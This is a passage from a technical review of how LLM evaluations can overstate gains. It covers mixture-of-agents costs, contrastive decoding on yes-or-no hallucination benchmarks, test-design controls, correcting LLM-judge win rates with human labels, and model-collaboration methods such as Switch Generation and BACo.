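Wang and colleagues compared costs in dollars, using prices from May 2024. MoA-Lite cost about as much per prompt as GPT-4o and scored 1.8 points higher on AlpacaEval, a difference within the noise. On Arena-Hard it scored 7.9 points lower, nearly three times the standard error. At similar cost, the mixture had no clear advantage over the strongest single model of the time. A second round of aggregation raised the full system's AlpacaEval score from 61.3% to 65.7% but made it 3.7 times as expensive.

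Newer models can also gain from aggregation without mixing different models. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) ran the original MoA as a baseline with one model, gpt-oss-120b, in every role. It averaged 77.7% over nine benchmarks, against 74.2% for a plain call and 76.1% for a single call with a request to reason step by step. The prompt alone produced about half of the gain. MoA beat the prompt by 7.6 points on a medical diagnosis test but trailed it by 5.1 points on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. These comparisons don't hold compute equal, so a vote over several step-by-step answers might have closed the remaining gap.

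*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams of ten agents, all running the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with a strong recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal dollar cost on eight tasks. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the Qwen teams' best result beat that of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four tasks. When the task was to formalise a mathematical proof, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team, but eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 while five GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored 47.9. The teams gained because their results varied more between runs, which helps only if the user can tell which run was best.

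Each team contains copies of one model, so the result supports using more computation on a cheaper model rather than mixing different models. A direct test of mixing would compare a mixed team, repeated samples of its best member and a leading single model, all on the same budget.

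## Contrastive decoding on yes-or-no hallucination tests

Benchmarks can overstate gains even when their scoring is objective. Some benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, test only whether the model can tell if an object appears in a photo. The answers are yes or no, so scoring them doesn't require an LLM judge, and their length and tone can't affect the score. Papers on contrastive decoding report good results on these benchmarks, but Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute the gains to two side effects: the model answers yes more often, and a filter removes many of the random errors that sampling causes. Later studies support this explanation for the best-known version of the method, while the gains from some other versions are better supported.

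### How contrastive decoding works

The original method, from *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), runs a strong "expert" language model and a weak "amateur" on the same text. It scores each possible next token by

log p_expert − log p_amateur,

which favours tokens that the expert finds much more likely than the amateur does. On its own, this rule would often pick nonsense. A token with a probability of 0.01% under the expert and 0.0001% under the amateur has a ratio of 100, while a sensible word with 60% and 30% has a ratio of only 2. The plausibility constraint prevents this by discarding every token whose probability under the expert is less than a fraction β of the top token's. If β is 0.1 and the top token has 60%, only tokens with at least 6% remain.

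Visual Contrastive Decoding, or VCD, comes from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). It runs one model twice, with the original photo and with a copy covered in random noise, and combines the logits as

(1 + α) · s_original − α · s_noisy,

usually with α = 1. The idea is that a model that can't see clearly falls back on habits learned from text, such as expecting chairs around a dining table, and that the subtraction removes those habits. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the photo and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) limits the second run to the parts of the image with the lowest attention scores.

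These methods resemble model combination, but they don't strictly combine models, because the same weights produce both distributions. They use the same arithmetic as proxy-tuning, except that the difference between the distributions comes from a damaged input instead of tuning. One variant, IBD, does use two models. According to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), it contrasts a model fine-tuned to rely more on the image with the ordinary version.

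### POPE and the balance of answers

POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of its three splits has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer is yes for exactly half of them. The other half are about objects that are not in the image. The random split uses any absent object, the popular split uses common ones, and the adversarial split uses objects that often appear alongside those in the image, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

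A model can gain accuracy on a yes-or-no hallucination test without getting better at telling whether an object is in the image. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and we sort them by the probability it gives to "yes".

| Probability of "yes" | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 75 | 5 |
| 40–50% | 12 | 5 |
| 30–40% | 5 | 15 |
| Under 30% | 8 | 75 |

If the model says yes above 50%, it correctly answers 75 of the 100 questions about present objects and 95 of the 100 about absent ones, for an accuracy of 85%. A decoding method that turns every answer in the 40–50% band into a yes has the same effect as lowering the cutoff to 40%, and it raises accuracy to 88.5%. The probabilities still rank the questions in the same order, so the model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones, and it now wrongly says yes to 10 absent objects instead of 5. Lowering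 the cutoff further, to 30%, reduces accuracy to 83.5%. The shift helps only while the model says yes too rarely. The gain also depends on how often the object is present in the test. If it were present in only one question in five, the first shift would gain 3 correct answers for every 5 it lost.

VCD produces this kind of shift because a model often can't find the object in a noisy photo. On POPE's random split, built from COCO photos, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to 39.2% of questions with the clean photos and 28.2% with the noisy ones. Subtracting a distribution that leans towards no pushes the result towards yes, whether or not the object is there. For example, if the logit for "yes" is 0.5 below the logit for "no" with the clean photo and 2 below it with the noisy one, VCD with α = 1 changes the difference to 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = +1. The probability of yes then rises from 38% to 73%.

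### Reproducing the gains without contrast

Yin and colleagues built two control methods designed only to push answers towards yes. Prompt-based adjustment adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. Output-layer modification changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photos, all with greedy decoding. The last column is the percentage of questions about absent objects that the model answered with yes. On a balanced test, this equals 50 plus the percentage of yes answers minus the accuracy.

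| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Average accuracy | False yes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 5.2 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.6 | 13.9 |
| SID | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 10.0 |
| Prompt-based adjustment | 87.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 6.1 |
| Output-layer modification | 89.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 10.1 |

On the random split, VCD's 1.5-point gain is the net result of the model finding about 130 more present objects and wrongly claiming to see about 85 more absent ones. Averaged over the three splits, VCD gains almost nothing in accuracy while false claims rise from 5% to 14%, a poor result for a method meant to reduce hallucination. The original POPE paper already reported the share of yes answers alongside accuracy, and *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) adds the share of absent objects that the model correctly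 rejects.

The explanation also implies that VCD should do badly where the model leans less towards no. On two other photo collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, VCD scored below plain greedy decoding in all 12 comparisons using the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. On GQA's adversarial split, where the smaller model already said yes too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%, and output-layer modification lowered it to 76.4%.

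Matching a method's score with an unrelated trick doesn't prove that the two work in the same way. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran a more direct test on the 9,000 COCO questions. They calculated the average amount by which each method moved the model towards yes or no, then applied that amount to every question. If the contrast held useful information about individual photos, replacing it with a constant should have lowered accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5% for VCD and from 85.9% to 86.4% for SID, and barely changed for ICD. The best single constant reached 86.9%, against 85.5% for greedy decoding. That constant was chosen on the test questions, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions leaves little room for overfitting.

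SID's contrastive shift carries some information about hallucination, contrary to what Bendre and colleagues conclude. Among the questions the model answered with yes, SID raised the log-odds of yes by 3.1 when the answer was correct and by 1.6 when it was hallucinated. But it still pushed hallucinated answers towards yes, and it didn't improve accuracy over a constant shift.

### Sampling that behaves like greedy decoding

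Many papers on contrastive decoding sample their answers, and sampling is a weak baseline for a yes-or-no question. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no", the right answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding always gets this right, while sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the plausibility constraint discards any option below 9.1% (a tenth of 91.2%), so "yes" disappears and sampling becomes greedy for this question. The constraint improves accuracy here without any subtraction, although it was meant only to keep the subtraction from promoting nonsense.

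Yin and colleagues tested sampling with the constraint alone. The table compares it with VCD, which includes the same constraint, and with greedy decoding, again for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | COCO random | COCO popular | COCO adversarial | GQA random | GQA popular | GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Sampling with constraint | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
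| VCD with sampling | 87.8 | 85.8 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 84.0 | 80.9 |

VCD beats greedy decoding by only 0.7 points on COCO's random split, where it appears to gain 4.2. It ties with greedy decoding on one other split and trails it by 2.5 to 5.3 points on the remaining four. A user would usually do better by switching off sampling, which also requires running the model only once.

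Yin and colleagues write that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain from contrastive decoding. This holds on GQA's popular and adversarial splits, but on COCO's random split the constraint accounts for only 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain. The shift towards yes probably explains much of the rest. They also write that the constraint's effect on GQA is about 2.5%, but their results show gains of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

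Some other studies, such as *Revisit What You See* (2025), avoid the problem by using greedy decoding for every method. In a similar check, *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) found that VCD scored below plain greedy decoding on all three POPE splits.

### Reading the answer

Even one-word answers can be scored incorrectly. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers with tokens for "Yes" and "No" that include a leading space. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a scoring rule that instead compares the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without the space, tokens the model never produced in 9,000 questions. On the adversarial split, this rule turned more than half of the model's "no" answers into "yes". The F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects found, fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers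 were the same.

That 6.1-point difference is larger than the adversarial gain in five of the six papers Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed. None of the six describes its rule for reading the answers, and Jayakumar and Thilak could not confirm that any published result used the faulty rule. A gain can still be informative if the researchers scored the method and its baseline the same way, but a baseline copied from another paper isn't safe to use.

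### Open-ended descriptions

A shift towards yes can't help when a model has to describe a photo in its own words. The usual test is CHAIR, which checks the objects named in a caption against a list of what the photo contains. One of its scores is the percentage of captions that name at least one object that isn't there, so lower is better. Bendre and colleagues measured it for three models on 500 photos, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The VCD and SID rows include sampling and the constraint.

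| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding has the lowest (best) score for every model, though its lead over SID on LLaVA could be due to chance. Adding contrast to the constraint made the score worse in five of the six comparisons. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment on LLaVA with random noise of the same average size and spread, the score improved from 57.2 to 51.4, while the same replacement for SID barely changed the score.

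These comparisons test contrastive methods that use sampling against ordinary greedy decoding, but VCD also does worse when it uses greedy decoding itself. It raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4% in Yin and colleagues' experiment and from 50.9% to 54.6% in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*.

A model can lower its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects, which is CHAIR's version of the answer-balance problem. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods on three models and measured coverage, meaning how many of the objects in the photo each caption mentioned. For one model, the correlation between hallucination and coverage was 0.73. VCD and M3ID, a related method that contrasts the model with a run without the image, increased both hallucination and coverage. Part of VCD's poor CHAIR score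 may therefore come from fuller descriptions. But fuller descriptions are not evidence of better vision. On MMSTAR, a broader test of perception and reasoning, none of the six methods raised the average score for more than one of the three models.

### Methods the criticism doesn't cover

Not all contrastive methods shift answers towards yes. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that VCD and SID made LLaVA-1.5-7B say yes more often for both present and absent objects, whereas ICD made it say yes less often for both. AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image, raised correct yes answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%, which a general shift towards yes or no can't do because it would move both rates in the same direction. SID still had slightly higher overall accuracy than AvisC, 84.7% against 84.5%, so a ranking by accuracy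 would favour the method with more false yes answers.

Chen and colleagues then replaced yes-or-no questions with multiple choice. For each of 2,000 photos, the model had to choose which of five objects was present. They also checked the logits before applying the constraint, to see whether the contrast favoured the correct option over the average of the wrong ones.

| Method | Contrast favours correct option, % of questions | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
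|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

VCD lowered accuracy on all four models in the study, which agrees with the criticism. SID and AvisC raised it on all four, so their contrast can provide useful information that POPE doesn't show. ICD's gain is less general, since the method lowered accuracy on both InstructBLIP models.

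The multiple-choice results don't rule out the greedy-decoding explanation, because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with sampling. A contrast that only strengthened the model's existing preferences would reduce sampling errors and favour the correct option on most questions. A greedy baseline would show how many answers the contrast really corrects.

*Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) introduces a newer method, VEGD. In all ten settings, across five recent models, VEGD lowered CHAIR's hallucination scores and raised the share of real objects mentioned. Saying less can't explain that result. Greedy decoding might, depending on what the paper's baseline, "regular decoding", involves.

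The clearest exception comes from models that process sound. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses greedy decoding as its baseline, and contrastive decoding still raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on the SAKURA benchmark from 69.6% to 82.7%, far beyond the margin of error. The same method added only 1.1 points for DeSTA2.5-Audio on SAKURA and lowered Audio Flamingo 3's average on the MMAU benchmark from 75.0% to 73.9%.

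## Designing a test that separates capability from style and length

The controls for prompting, compute, length and judge bias work best as one procedure, starting with the steps that take the least work. Human verdicts can then be used to check the judge, but correcting a win rate with them takes more labels than one might expect. Two recent studies that combine a base model with its own tuned versions take some of these steps. Both include a random control, which produced most of the gain on at least one benchmark.

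### The order of the steps

| Step | What it rules out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt every component well | A gain that a better prompt would also give | A few prompts per model, tried on separate questions |
| Score every component alone | A gain over the weaker model only | One test run per component |
| Give the best component the same compute | A gain from extra attempts | As much computation as the combination |
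| Replace the method's choices with random ones | A gain that any mixing would give | One more run of the combination |
| Report raw and length-controlled win rates, with answer lengths | A gain from longer answers | Very little once the judge has run |
| Repeat with a judge from another family | A preference for related models | A second set of judge calls |
| Add knowledge-based tasks | A gain in style alone | One run per system, without a judge |
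| Collect human verdicts on a sample | Errors that LLM judges share | Paid annotators |

The prompts should be settled first because every later comparison depends on them. A base model needs worked examples and a setting that stops it from repeating itself, and a tuned model needs the chat format from its training. The combination should get the same worked examples as its components, or the comparison will partly measure the difference in prompts.

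Researchers should use development questions to choose prompts, thresholds and mixing weights, and fix these before testing. They should also use the development questions to pick the best component. Picking it by test score would bias the comparison against the combination, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

How much compute the baseline should get depends on the method. Nudging can run at almost the base model's normal speed, so one answer from the base model is close to a fair match. Weak-to-strong search generates up to 16 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, so its best component should get up to 16 attempts. A majority vote can combine these attempts on questions with checkable answers, while on open requests the component can choose among its own answers or rewrite them.

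The random version keeps both models but drops the rule for choosing between them. If it scores as well as the original, the models may still complement each other, but the rule adds nothing.

For open-ended requests, the judge should compare the combination directly with the best component, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. Publishing the answer lengths and the win rate with and without the length-control regression shows how much of the gain depends on length. Stripping the markdown from both answers removes one feature that the regression doesn't adjust for. At least one judge should be unrelated to the component models and to any model that wrote or rated the guidance model's training data.

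A researcher can often stop before bringing in other judges or annotators. If the best component model matches the combination on every test at equal compute, there is no quality gain for them to confirm.

### Choosing knowledge-based tasks

The large model can contribute only if it contains more knowledge than the guidance model. On TriviaQA, for example, proxy-tuning benefited from a 70B base model but not from a 13B one, so a study with only the 13B model would have missed that the method can transfer knowledge. Researchers can check whether the large model has this advantage by scoring each model separately, with worked examples in the prompt, before combining them.

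Those scores also help interpret the result. Suppose the guidance model answers 560 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the base model answers 690 when given worked examples. A combination that scores 560 shows no sign of using the base model's extra knowledge. A score of 630 suggests it uses some, but giving the base model worked examples would work better. Only a score clearly above 690 shows a gain in quality over both models.

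A program should be able to check the answers without a judge. Short factual answers with listed aliases, numbers, multiple-choice letters and code with unit tests all qualify. Free-form answers to TruthfulQA don't, because a classifier has to score them.

A system's score must not depend on its answer format. One warning sign is a multiple-choice score below chance, such as Gemma-2-27b's MMLU score with a bare prompt. Another is that the scorer fails to find an answer much more often for some systems than for others. Worked examples in the prompt usually help with both problems because they show every system the expected format.

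The questions shouldn't be in any component's training data. If the large model has memorised them, the combination can beat the guidance model by reciting answers, which is weak evidence of how it would do on new questions. The test can instead use new questions about old facts, or reasoning problems with newly generated numbers. Questions about facts from after the models were trained would also be unseen, but they can't test the large model's greater knowledge.

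The test also needs the right difficulty. If both components score close to zero, as they might on very obscure facts, even a perfect transfer of knowledge would raise the score by only a few points.

### What knowledge-based tasks miss

A combination can be useful without answering more questions correctly. Nudging made Gemma-2-27b easier to use with a bare prompt, but an accuracy test with worked examples wouldn't show that benefit. A trivia score doesn't measure whether a model explains itself clearly or refuses harmful requests. A paper that claims those benefits needs to test for them, for example by running a safety test with a separate classifier or by asking readers questions about an explanation they have just read.

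Answer extraction can also fail more often on one system than another, as it did when Qwen guided the mathematics model Mathstral. Worked examples don't always prevent this, because a combination of models may keep writing after the answer. Researchers can read 50 answers marked wrong from each system and count how many are correct but in the wrong form. They can also score every system under both a strict rule and a lenient one. If the systems rank differently under the two rules, the test hasn't measured knowledge reliably.

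### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening to estimate what the win rate would be if people had judged every pair. The formula needs two rates, which researchers estimate from a sample of pairs with both human and LLM verdicts. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge picks the system's answer when people do. Specificity is the probability that the judge picks the reference answer when people do. Then

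corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a system wins 60% of comparisons under a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75. The corrected rate is 0.35/0.60, or about 58%.

Now suppose that the answers that should lose are long, and the judge wrongly prefers more of them, so specificity falls to 0.65. The same 60% is then corrected to 0.25/0.50, or 50%. Out of 100 pairs, people would give the system 50 wins and 50 losses. The judge scores 42.5 of the wins and 17.5 of the losses as wins, for a total of 60, so the system's whole lead over the reference comes from judging errors. A researcher who had estimated specificity from a different system with shorter answers might have used 0.75 and reported 58%.

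If the judge has the same error rates for two systems, it understates the difference in their win rates. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, a true difference of 10 points appears as 6. Apart from chance, a judge can exaggerate the difference only if its error rates differ between the two systems. Researchers comparing a combination with its baseline therefore need to label pairs from both systems and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

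*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) gives a possible example involving scores rather than wins. It compares the raw output of a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into source code, with versions tidied up by a language model. A judge and a human rater both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the rater's. Nearly all of the difference came from the judge's lower scores for the raw output. With one rater and 20 pairs, it isn't clear whose scores were right, but the rankings alone would have hidden the disagreement. A judge that is too harsh on a base model's untidy answers would similarly inflate the gain from combining models.

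The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled pairs as on the test pairs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length or style can break this assumption. They suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers, correcting the win rate within each group, and then combining the results. Each group has fewer labels, so its estimated error rates are less certain.

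The labels are a problem even without such groups. With 805 prompts and 200 labelled pairs, split evenly between human wins for each side, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected 58% a confidence interval of about 48% to 69%. The uncorrected 60% would have an interval of 57% to 63%, which looks like a clear win but ignores the judge's errors. Having people judge 200 randomly chosen test pairs and reporting that win rate directly would give a narrower interval than the corrected one, about 51% to 65%.

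A more accurate judge can reverse that comparison. Lee and colleagues show that, when test prompts are unlimited and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat using the same number of human verdicts directly only if both rates exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate.

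Correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues used human votes to rank six models, then repeatedly set aside 10% of the votes as labels and tried to recover the ranking from a judge's verdicts. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, correction raised the share of trials with the right order from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46% because the estimated error rates were noisy. With 40% of the votes as labels, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) used a different kind of calibration, adjusting judges' scores to match human ratings. This hardly changed the judges' overall agreement with people and lowered it for some judges.

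A simpler estimate starts with the judge's win rate and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled pairs. It is biased if the true win rate differs between the labelled pairs and the test pairs, but labelling a random sample of the test pairs avoids this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) finds that calibrating a judge's continuous scores takes fewer labels than correcting its yes-or-no verdicts, though it is less robust when the labelled data differ from the test data. In that study, a trusted label costs about 16 times as much as a judge's score.

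Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when they are, the judge's estimated error rates measure agreement with the annotator, not correctness. Researchers can correct for known human error rates if the annotator and the judge err independently. Errors caused by answer length are unlikely to be independent, because people and LLM judges both tend to favour longer answers.

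### Switch Generation

In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), Feng, Yu and colleagues have three versions of an 8B Llama model take turns writing one answer. The three are the base model, an instruction-tuned model, and an aligned model that has also had preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A fourth model, the switcher, chooses which of them writes the next 50 tokens. To train the switcher, they let each model continue a partial answer, completed each continuation many times with random switching, and recorded which model's continuation led to the best average score.

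The study reports that collaboration beat the individual models on 16 of 18 tasks. But that figure includes any task where at least one of ten collaboration methods beat the best of three component models, so collaboration had more chances to score high. Switch Generation itself beat every component model and every other method on 13 tasks.

Its evaluation takes several of the recommended steps. Feng and colleagues score each component alone, choose the switcher's training settings on development questions, and include knowledge-based tasks. They also test random switching on five tasks, four of which appear here. (BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems, and PopQA asks for facts about people, places and works.)

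| Test | Base | Instruction-tuned | Aligned | Random switching | Trained switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 38.1 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 53.1 | 58.3 |
| GSM8K | 27.2 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 44.7 | 59.6 |
| PopQA | 15.3 | 26.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 37.7 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 10.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 27.1 | 39.2 |

On BBH, trained switching beats the best component by 20.2 points, and random switching beats it by 15. On the other three tests in the table, random switching scores below the best component, so the trained switcher matters there. On the fifth task, about human values, random switching scores slightly higher than the trained switcher, and both score below the instruction-tuned model alone.

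The main weakness is prompting. Every system answered without worked examples and could write at most 512 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 5.1% and the aligned model 10.4%. Most questions there have ten options, so guessing would get about 10%. In Lin and Zhang's tests, an 8B Llama chat model scored 44.1% on the same benchmark. The models were tuned differently, but such low scores suggest trouble with the answer format. In Switch Generation, the aligned model writes the first and last segments by default, which might help the combination state its answer in the expected format.

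On GSM8K, the combination's 2.8-point lead over the aligned model is within the noise for 1,000 questions. The combination scored 59.6%, which is also only about 4 points above the 55.3% that Hayase and colleagues measured for the same base model alone, prompted with five worked examples.

PopQA provides better evidence, because the 6.5-point lead over the aligned model is about three times its standard error. But the switcher, unlike the three component models, learned from PopQA's development questions. A fairer baseline would be the aligned model tuned on those questions too. Feng and colleagues partly address this by testing a switcher on six tasks that weren't in its training. It beat the best component on all six, with the largest gain on the competition problems in MATH, from 28.7% to 37.4%.

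None of the 11 baselines draws several answers from the aligned model and takes a vote. This omission also affects the claim that Switch Generation solves problems that none of its components can. On three tasks, the questions that it solved and all three components missed made up 10.7% of the total, while those that it missed and at least one component solved made up 8.2%. Because the models sample their answers, the same three models would also have solved some of the questions they missed if they had tried a second time.

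### Base-aligned collaboration

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine a base model and its aligned version with a different aim, to make answers both varied and good. An aligned model tends to give nearly the same answer to a repeated request, while a base model's answers vary more but are worse. Their method, BACo, chooses between the two at each word. In the best version, the aligned model supplies punctuation and formatting, and the base model supplies the words it is uncertain about. Nudging does the opposite, using the tuned model where the base model is uncertain.

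BACo is meant to produce varied answers, so accuracy alone can't show whether it works. Wang and colleagues generate ten answers to each prompt and plot each of 11 diversity measures against each of two quality measures as the threshold changes. Coverage is the area under the curve, averaged over the 22 combinations, and higher values mean a better trade-off. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers.

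| System | Coverage, all measures | Coverage, diversity of meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| Nudging | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| BACo, random choice of model | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| BACo, best rule | 0.474 | 0.452 |

Random switching achieves 92% of the best rule's gain in Coverage over the aligned model, and 87% when only diversity of meaning counts, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the rule. The base model does seem to contribute, because applying the same rule to two aligned models gave a Coverage of only 0.014. The designed rule's advantage is clearer on a second measure, the share of the best available trade-offs that each version provides, where it scores 31% against 22% for random switching.

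The two quality measures could be more independent. One is the probability the aligned model assigns to the text, so part of the combination is scoring the combination's output. The other comes from a reward model based on Gemma, a different family, but Wang and colleagues average its scores without adjusting for length. In their sample stories, the answer was 46 tokens long with the base model alone and 146 with the aligned model alone, so the setting that controls diversity may also change length.

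Four annotators rated BACo's answers 4.04 out of 5 for quality on NoveltyBench and the aligned model's 2.83, although the reward model had scored the two almost equally. The automatic score may have understated BACo's quality. However, the aligned model's average reward in this comparison was 5.93, well below the 7.62 it received in a preliminary test on other prompts. If the researchers had raised its temperature to make its answers more varied, the annotators may have been comparing BACo with unusually poor answers from the aligned model.

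Wang and colleagues also used GSM8K to check that BACo's greater variety didn't come from wrong answers. At similar accuracy, its solutions varied more than the aligned model's. This supports the claim that BACo increases diversity, but doesn't show any gain in mathematical ability.

BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer and the aligned model took 9.8. In the time BACo needs for ten answers, the aligned model could write about 23, and a program could keep the ten good ones that vary most. Comparing BACo with that baseline would show whether the base model adds variety that extra sampling can't. BACo's advantage over nudging depends on the models and the measure. With Olmo2, nudging had the higher Coverage, 0.281 against 0.236, although BACo provided far more of the best trade-offs.
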